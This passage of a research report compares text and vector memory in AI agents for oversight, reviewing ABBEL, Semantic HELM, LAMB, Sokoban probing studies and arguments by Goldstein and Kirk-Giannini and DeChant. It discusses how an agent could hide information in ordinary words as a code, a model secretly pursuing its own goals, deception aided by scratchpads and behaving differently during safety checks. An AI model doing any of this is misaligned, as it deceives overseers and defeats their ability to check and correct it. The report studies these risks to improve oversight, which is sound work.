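Even agents with good notes may use another source of information if they have one. Lidayan and colleagues found this with models that had both a belief state and the full history.

Semantic HELM and ABBEL both have a text bottleneck, but they need different tests. With Semantic HELM, the researcher has to rerun the language model on the edited words. If the agent still goes to the same object, she can compare the old and new memory vectors. If the vectors are almost identical, the effect of the edit faded as the model processed later words. If they differ clearly, the policy received the difference but didn't act on it. The policy also receives the current image separately, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the view at the split is the same in both runs.

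ABBEL is simpler to test because the model chooses its action directly from the sentences in its belief state. This design guarantees that if two histories lead to exactly the same belief state, the agent has the same probability of choosing each action in both cases. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the belief state, since an agent that always turns left would also have the same probabilities in both cases.

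Even if all of an agent's information about the past passes through readable text, the agent may not read that text as a person would. Suppose an agent writes "I have left the first room" after seeing a ball and "I left the first room" after seeing a key. Both sentences are true, and a person would take them to mean the same thing. The agent could still go to the correct object every time by using the word "have" as a code for the ball. A person reading its memory would not learn which object it had seen.

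Researchers could check for this with two kinds of edit. If they reword the belief state without changing its meaning, the action should stay the same. If they change one fact and leave the rest of the wording unchanged, the action should change to fit the new fact. An agent that uses "have" as a code would fail the first test, and an agent that swaps "ball" and "key" would fail the second because it would go to the wrong object.

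Neither Lidayan and colleagues nor Paischer and colleagues appear to have published a test of whether editing an agent's memory changes its actions. Lidayan and colleagues traced many failures to errors in the belief states, which suggests that their agents acted on the text. But a hard game could cause both a bad belief and a bad guess even if the agent ignored the belief, and only editing the belief would show whether it affected the guess.

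## Is memory in words better for oversight than memory in vectors?

Oversight means checking what an agent is doing and stepping in if something is wrong. Memory in words helps because a reader can notice a problem they hadn't thought to look for. But researchers can also read some information from an agent's vectors. In the puzzle game Sokoban, they have tested whether the agent acts on that information, which nobody appears to have done for Semantic HELM or ABBEL. Vectors may also make agents cheaper to run and more successful, although the best recent comparison doesn't show that the vectors themselves are the reason.

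### The case for words

Two philosophers have made some of the boldest claims for agents that store their thoughts as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A language agent keeps its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in a file.
2. The program around the language model gives each sentence its role. It feeds the beliefs and goals to the model, the model writes a plan, and the agent carries out the plan.
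3. People can therefore find out what the agent is trying to do, and why, by reading the file.
4. If the agent plans something dangerous, people or a less capable AI can notice and shut it down.

They also think that goals are easier to specify correctly in words than with rewards. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and its model would distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

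To show how much this could matter, they start from an earlier estimate of the risk that people lose control of a very capable AI, with catastrophic results. That estimate multiplies four probabilities, 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, to get about 10%. If language agents cut two of these probabilities by a factor of ten and halve another, the risk falls to about 0.05%. With more modest cuts, it falls to 1.9%. These numbers illustrate their judgement but aren't evidence for it, so the argument depends on whether step 3 is right.

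### Could a stored sentence mean its opposite?

A critic can object that a program may use a sentence in any way its designer likes. Suppose someone adds a function that reverses the meaning of each task before the agent stores it, and reverses it again when the agent reads it. An agent told to book a flight would store "Do not book the flight" and then book it. A person who read the stored task would understand the English but be wrong about what the agent was going to do.

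The two philosophers reply that the text can depart from its ordinary meaning as long as people can work out a translation from the agent's architecture. Someone who knows about the reversing function can read "Do not book the flight" as "Book the flight".

This is a good reply to that example because the function is a few lines of code. It is much weaker if the reversal happens inside the language model. Two agents in the corridor task could run the same program, which puts the agent's note into the model's prompt and carries out the model's answer. One model chooses the object named in the note, while the other has learned to choose the opposite object. Nobody could tell the agents apart by reading the program, because the difference is in billions of weights. If we count the weights as part of the architecture, finding the translation means working out what a large neural network does,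 which readable text was supposed to let us avoid.

Researchers could still find this reversal by editing the note and watching the agent, but they would learn only about the kinds of sentences they tested. A pretrained model normally uses English in the ordinary way, so the ordinary meaning is a sensible first guess. This makes the reply plausible for many agents, but researchers have to test it for each one. The two philosophers accept that their safety claims need such tests.

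Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether the language model could secretly pursue its own goals through the agent. They think this would be difficult because nobody tells the model that it is controlling an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. To follow a long-term plan, it would have to leave information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

Some of this is out of date, because ABBEL prompts the model directly for the next action and trains the same model both to write the memory and to act on it. Such a model could in principle hide information in its memory by using ordinary words as a code, like "have" in the corridor example.

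### Why would an agent write down the truth?

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) discuss systems that can act only by communicating in text. They expect people to find such a system's explanations easier to follow than a robot's movements, but warn that the system needs an incentive to give true and useful ones. They also think its internal workings would probably be as hard to understand as those of other agents.

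An agent whose only record of the past is text has some incentive to keep that record accurate, because false notes tend to lose it reward. But this incentive covers only facts that affect the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a vase and its reward depends only on how clean the floor is. Once it has swept up the pieces, remembering the vase won't earn it anything, so training gives it no reason to record the breakage, even though that is what its owner would most want to read about.

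Grading the memory can add the missing incentive, as it did for ABBEL's digits in Combination Lock. It does so only for facts that the grader checks, so a grader for the robot would also have to check facts about the vase.

### What would make an agent's memory safe?

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, asks instead what an agent might do with a better memory. Episodic memory is an agent's memory of particular events it took part in, including what happened, where and when.

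He sees several benefits for oversight. People can't watch everything a robot does on a long task, but they could check its memories afterwards. An accurate history of what it did is also the starting point for explaining why it did it. An agent with internet access can look up most facts about the world but not its own past, so people could control what it knows about itself by controlling its memory.

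The same memory could make the agent more dangerous:

- **Deception.** To keep up a complicated lie, an agent has to remember what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is only a crude form of memory, so this is weak evidence about memories of past events.
- **Privacy.** A household robot could remember things about one family member and reveal them to another.
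- **Unpredictable behaviour.** A robot might see its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later walk into the neighbour's flat to get some, without understanding that the owner had asked first.
- **Evading tests.** An agent could learn when safety checks usually happen and behave differently at those times.

DeChant proposes four principles in response. The table compares them with the two main designs in this report.

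| Principle | Semantic HELM | ABBEL |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the memory accurately | Partly. The words are readable but can be wrong. | Partly. The sentences are readable but can be false or incomplete. |
| Users can add and delete memories | Yes, if the language model processes the changed list again. | Yes, but other sentences may still depend on a deleted fact. |
| Users can separate the memory from the rest of the system | Yes for the word list, but the agent acts on vectors made from it. | Yes. The memory is a separate piece of text. |
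| The agent can't edit its memories | Yes. A fixed procedure chooses the words. | No. The agent rewrites its memory at every step. |

Deleting a fact from ABBEL's memory can leave behind conclusions the agent drew from it. For example, if the agent used a customer's address to choose the nearest shop and a user then deletes the address, anyone who reads the shop's name can still tell roughly where the customer lives. This problem is smaller in Semantic HELM because its list doesn't contain conclusions.

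Semantic HELM's agent can't choose which words are stored in its memory, but it can influence them by choosing where to look. For example, if it never turns towards a broken vase, it won't store the word "vase".

ABBEL clearly breaks DeChant's principle against editing memories. He accepts that an agent has to process a memory when it first stores it, but wants it to stay unchanged afterwards. He worries that if an agent's reward depends on what it reports from memory, changing the memory may be easier than doing the work. ABBEL's reward for success comes from the game, so an agent can't earn it directly by writing false notes. But the agent can still drop a true fact by mistake, and the current text won't show that the fact was ever there.

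A log of observations and old belief states that the agent can't change would let people see what it had removed.

DeChant allows memories that are only indirectly interpretable, as long as people can get accurate and relevant answers from them. A vector could meet this standard if researchers had a reliable way to read it.

### Reading an agent's plans from its vectors

The best examples come from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a trained Sokoban agent that uses a recurrent network called a DRC. The network has three LSTM layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board.

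They wanted to know whether these numbers contain a plan. For every square, they recorded whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple program that gives each possible answer *k* a score:

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers for one square, and $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns for answer $k$. The five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and the probe picks the one with the highest score. It did far better than a probe given only the board, so the agent's vectors contained information about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the image. A second kind of probe did the same for the agent's own route.

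This doesn't yet show that the agent uses the information. To test that, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" weights to the agent's numbers for squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

In the network's last layer, this made the agent take the long way round in 98.8% of levels. Changing the route of a box instead worked in 80.6%. Weights from untrained probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1% respectively, so even random changes sometimes diverted the agent.

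### Can a probe find information that the agent doesn't use?

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried something similar on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probes predicted the direction of boxes with an F1 score of 86.4 and the agent's own direction with 72.3. An F1 score counts both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. When they changed the vectors, boxes went in the new direction in 49.3% of cases, but the agent did so in only 7.1%. So a probe can predict a move quite well even when changing the vectors it reads has little effect on that move.

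Some of the failures occurred because the agent avoided pushing a box to a place where it would get stuck. The researchers therefore also tried every other direction and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious dead end. The success rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

A year later, part of the same team found that they didn't need probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked at the network's 96 channels one by one. Each channel has one number for every square of the board, so they could lay it over the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will later move right. Other channels are for moves in other directions or for the agent's moves. The team called 59 of them path channels, because together these hold the plan.

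They then erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The table shows how often changing a stored plan changed the next move or the route in each of these studies.

| Test | Agent's own movement | Movement of a box |
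|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted levels, probes, last layer | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Hard levels, probes, average | 7.1% | 49.3% |
| Hard levels, probes, at least one direction works | 20.7% | 82.5% |
| Standard levels, path channels, at least one direction works | 53.2% | 86.3% |

The results for boxes are fairly consistent once we allow for dead ends, but those for the agent's own movement vary greatly, probably because the tests differ. In the handcrafted levels, the agent had a clear choice between two routes, and the researchers kept changing the vectors as it moved. According to the later study, the agent's own channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

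These results show that researchers can read some hidden states. But Sokoban suits the method unusually well. The network keeps separate numbers for each square, so researchers know where to look. An ordinary LSTM has no such layout. Even with this advantage, they couldn't explain 21 of the 96 channels. The agent also sees the whole board, so these experiments found plans, not memories of things it can no longer see.

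### Reading stored facts

Probes can find remembered facts too. *ALER* (2026) tested agents in T-shaped mazes where a cue and a set of rules determine which way to turn. With the most complicated rules, a probe on the agent's hidden state at the junction identified the cue 98% of the time, but the required turn only 70% of the time. In successful episodes alone, it identified the required turn 87% of the time. In those episodes, the required turn is also the turn the agent is about to make, so the probe may be detecting the agent's choice rather than better memory.

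*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) trained a probe to identify the first object from the hidden state in MemoryS13, a version of the corridor task. The probe scored between 0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, even on an untrained network with random weights. A random recurrent network mixes each observation into its hidden state, and traces of the ball or key can last long enough for a probe to find them. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to remember the object, let alone that it uses the memory.

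*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a recurrent puzzle-solving network. Probes identified parts of the network's solution with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions the probes used showed that those directions had no special role in the network's calculations.

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Someone has to decide what to look for, collect labelled examples and train the probe, and a new network needs new probes. A person reading "I copied the customer's password" can spot a problem without any of this. But text can leave out the password, and a probe might find it in the vector. Both methods need a further test of whether the agent acts on what people have read. The Sokoban study included that test, so for this one game its evidence is stronger than a readable note that nobody has edited to see whether the agent's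 behaviour changes.

### LAMB: a language model with a memory of vectors

Language agents can also keep their memory in vectors. Systems such as Gist tokens and ICAE compress text into a few learned vectors, and Mem-W and MemGen apply the idea to agents. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) use vectors to track several possibilities at once. They argue that written beliefs tend to drop evidence or settle on one explanation too early.

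LAMB's memory has three parts:

$$B_t = \big(c_t,\ \{\delta_t^i\}_{i=1}^{K},\ w_t\big)$$

The shared vector $c_t$ is meant to hold what the agent has established. Each of the *K* = 8 vectors $\delta_t^i$ is meant to hold one hypothesis about what is still uncertain, and $w_t$ gives each hypothesis a weight. If the agent is looking for a laptop, $c_t$ could record that the dresser is empty, while one hypothesis could be that the laptop is in the drawer and another that it is on the shelf.

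After each action, LAMB checks how well each hypothesis predicted the result $r_t$:

$$\ell_t^i = \log p\big(r_t \mid c_{t-1}, \delta_{t-1}^i, a_{t-1}\big)$$

Each hypothesis then gets an evidence score, which is its own $\ell_t^i$ minus the average for all the hypotheses.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the agent opens the drawer and finds it empty. This result had a probability of 0.1 under the "drawer" hypothesis and 0.9 under the "shelf" hypothesis. The natural logs of these probabilities are −2.30 and −0.11. Subtracting their average, −1.20, gives evidence scores of −1.10 and +1.10. A trained network uses these scores to update the hypotheses and then calculates new weights. This resembles Kaelbling and colleagues' belief update, but like ABBEL's version, it is learned and not exact.

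As a last step, the agent turns the memory into 12 vectors and puts them before the current observation, like 12 extra tokens. The language model, Qwen3-8B, then writes only the next action. The researchers trained the system to imitate expert actions and to predict facts that the simulator supplied only during training.

They compared it with several agents, including PABU, which keeps a written record of its progress and of selected actions and observations. ALFWorld is the set of household tasks from earlier sections, and ScienceWorld consists of science experiments described in text. BabyAI is a set of grid worlds, and Crafter is a survival game. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the first two and the average progress in the others.

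| Agent | Memory | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | Vectors | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU | Text | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| AgentEvol | Full history | 88.0 | 39.5 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the tasks | Full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, not trained on the tasks | Full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

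LAMB did much better than PABU on ScienceWorld and Crafter, although the Crafter test used only ten game worlds. Gemini 3 Flash beat Ding and colleagues' agent on ALFWorld without any training on the task, although they claim that their agent decisively outperforms leading commercial models. Belief Memory, the system that stores several explanations as text, scored 6.0% on ALFWorld here, but its creators reported 59.9% in a different setup. These scores therefore depend heavily on how researchers run each system.

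### How much do vectors save?

The researchers also measured the average cost of an ALFWorld task.

| Agent | Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with full history, not trained on the tasks | 41.2 | 297,154 | 657 | 60.2 |
| AgentEvol | 15.2 | 19,185 | 351 | 12.3 |
| PABU | 13.2 | 5,037 | 499 | 42.0 |
| LAMB | 13.9 | 4,015 | 211 | 18.5 |

LAMB used almost 99% fewer input tokens than the untrained Qwen3-8B, but PABU used 98% fewer with written memory, so most of the reduction doesn't come from using vectors. Both agents dropped most of the history and finished in a third of the steps. Compared with PABU, LAMB used 20% fewer input tokens and took 56% less time, mainly because it didn't write out its memory. But AgentEvol kept its full history and was faster than either, so fewer tokens don't always mean less time.

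### Did LAMB do better because it uses vectors?

Ding and colleagues also retrained LAMB with parts missing. When they replaced its structured memory with 12 ordinary learned vectors, it completed 51.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 50 steps, compared with 95.5% for the full system. An agent whose language model received no memory vectors completed 82.0%. So a badly designed vector memory can be much worse than none, and most of these tasks hardly need a memory.

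Training on the simulator's facts also mattered. Without it, LAMB completed 86.5% of tasks within 30 steps, the same as PABU. No written memory in this comparison was trained on these facts, so LAMB's lead on this benchmark may come from the extra training signal and not from the format of its memory.

PABU also wasted about 20% of its actions on ALFWorld by repeating failed actions without fixing the cause. LAMB never did this. The researchers blame a limitation of written summaries, which often record that the agent did something but not whether it worked. But a written summary can easily include the outcome, as in "I tried the door and it was locked." The result therefore shows a weakness in what PABU records, which better training might correct.

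In another test, a probe had to identify which of four observations the agent had seen eight steps earlier. It succeeded 98.4% of the time with LAMB's shared vector, 42.2% with AgentEvol's full history and 25.0% with PABU's summary, which is no better than guessing. The full history scored low even though it contains the observation word for word, because the test averaged all the text into a single vector before giving it to the probe. When a language model read the text instead, it scored 100% with a full history and 33.3% with PABU's summary. PABU's summary had therefore lost the information, but storing memory as text does not in itself cause that loss.

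Other comparisons give mixed results. Semantic HELM's words mostly matched or beat HELMv2's vectors, while RoboMME's visual features beat written subgoals on average. None of these studies varied only the format, and all measured how well the agent did its task. For oversight, we would also want to know which format helps people catch more problems.

### Could people oversee an agent like LAMB?

People can't read LAMB's memory directly. The researchers say that their training makes the vectors more likely to divide the information as intended, but doesn't guarantee it. A vector that is supposed to mean "the laptop is in the drawer" may not correspond to any hypothesis a person would recognise. The researchers showed that the eight hypothesis vectors differ from each other by looking at which words the language model associates with each one, but this doesn't show what the vectors mean.

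LAMB is trained with a part that predicts facts about the world from the memory, such as where an object is. Developers could help people oversee the agent by keeping this part running and showing them its answers, as a built-in probe. They would have to measure how often the answers are right, then change the vectors and see whether the agent acts accordingly. The probe would still cover only the kinds of facts that the simulator supplied.

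How much this matters depends on what people want to know. They can find out what an agent did by saving its observations and actions in a log that the agent can't edit, which works equally well whether its memory is made of words or vectors. To find out why it did something, they need to know what information it was acting on, and the log doesn't show what the agent had forgotten or misunderstood. A readable memory could help with this, which could justify some drawbacks, provided the agent really uses it.
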